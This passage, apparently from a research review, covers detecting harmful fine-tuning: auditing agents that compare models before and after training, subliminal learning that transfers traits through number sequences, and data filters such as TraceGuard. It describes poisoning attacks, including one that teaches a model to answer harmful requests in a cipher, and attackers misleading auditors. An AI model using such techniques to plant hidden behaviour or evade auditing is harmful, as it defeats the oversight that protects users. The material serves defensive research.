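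Small amounts of poison would be a harder test. The agent typically reads 100–200 of 1,000 examples. If ten were poisoned, a random sample of 150 would miss all of them about 20% of the time. Except for the clean ones, the mixed datasets in the benchmark contained at least 10% bad examples.

### Auditing the model after fine-tuning

Another approach is to train the model on the batch, then have an AI agent compare the result with the original before deployment. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent the training data and both models. The agent could query the models, run tests and write code, and it ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

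One test used eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20 audits of each. With all tools available, a threshold of 9 caught 56.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
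| The same, plus a harmful-request test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Comparing the two models without seeing the data was almost useless, because the agent had no basis for choosing its questions. One attack trained the model to answer harmful requests only in a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from the training examples, asked both models how to make a bomb, and decoded the new model's harmful reply. The original model gave a confused reply.

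The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Making the threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm cut the detection rate with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Even at the published rates, if 1% of fine-tuning jobs were malicious, only about 36% of alarms would be genuine.

When auditors could only inspect the data and question both models, an agent that reviewed ten audits caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and current models may well do better. Attackers can also adapt, for instance by adding training examples meant to mislead the auditor, although the researchers' own attempts to distract it failed.

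### Subliminal learning as a test case

In subliminal learning, which researchers described in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data that have no visible connection to the trait. For example, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers, yet a "student" model fine-tuned on them starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

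Reading the data doesn't help here. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built similar datasets that favoured pandas, the UK, New York City or Ronald Reagan without mentioning them. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's judgement of the content both gave a predicted bias of zero.

Their alternative estimates the effect of training without changing any weights. It averages the model's activations over the batch, adds a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions, and checks whether the answers change. For the panda data this took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for LoRA fine-tuning. The table shows how often one model named each favourite.

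| Favourite | Before | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases but greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. For New York it predicted a rise instead of the collapse that occurred, though fine-tuning on ordinary data caused nearly the same collapse. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a defender could not do before training. Their biased batches contained only examples from the biased source, so the method remains untested on batches that mix a few such examples with many clean ones.

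Comparing a model before and after trial training can reveal a trait passed on by the data, if the trial resembles the real training and use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers about favourite animals. After LoRA training, the figure was 50.4% at rank 32 but 1.0% at rank 2. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

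Screening with a LoRA trial could therefore hold back a batch that would be harmless in full training, or pass one that would be harmful at a different rank. These results come from open-weight models. The original researchers also found the effect in OpenAI models, using a fine-tuning service whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

Knowing what to ask matters as much as the training settings. The auditing agents of Egler and colleagues caught subliminal learning less often than any other attack. When they did catch it, they often wrongly flagged the instruction to reply with "just the numbers" as an attempt to get around the model's safety training.

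### What developers do now

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models already run some checks. Egler and colleagues list training-data filters, safety tests of the finished model (citing OpenAI and Microsoft), and moderation during use. All eight of their attacks got through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier using their forecasting signals caught problematic examples that OpenAI's filter had missed. Removing flagged examples from a real chat dataset usually improved multiple-choice safety scores, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

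Newer filters are designed to set their thresholds from the data being screened. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks image-text pairs by several signs of poisoning, then uses the agreement between the rankings to decide how many to remove. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It also removed data from collections that contained no poison, and it missed some attacks designed to evade it. Removing 5.4% of a clean collection of a million pairs would needlessly discard 54,000, so a threshold set from suspect data still needs to be checked against clean batches.
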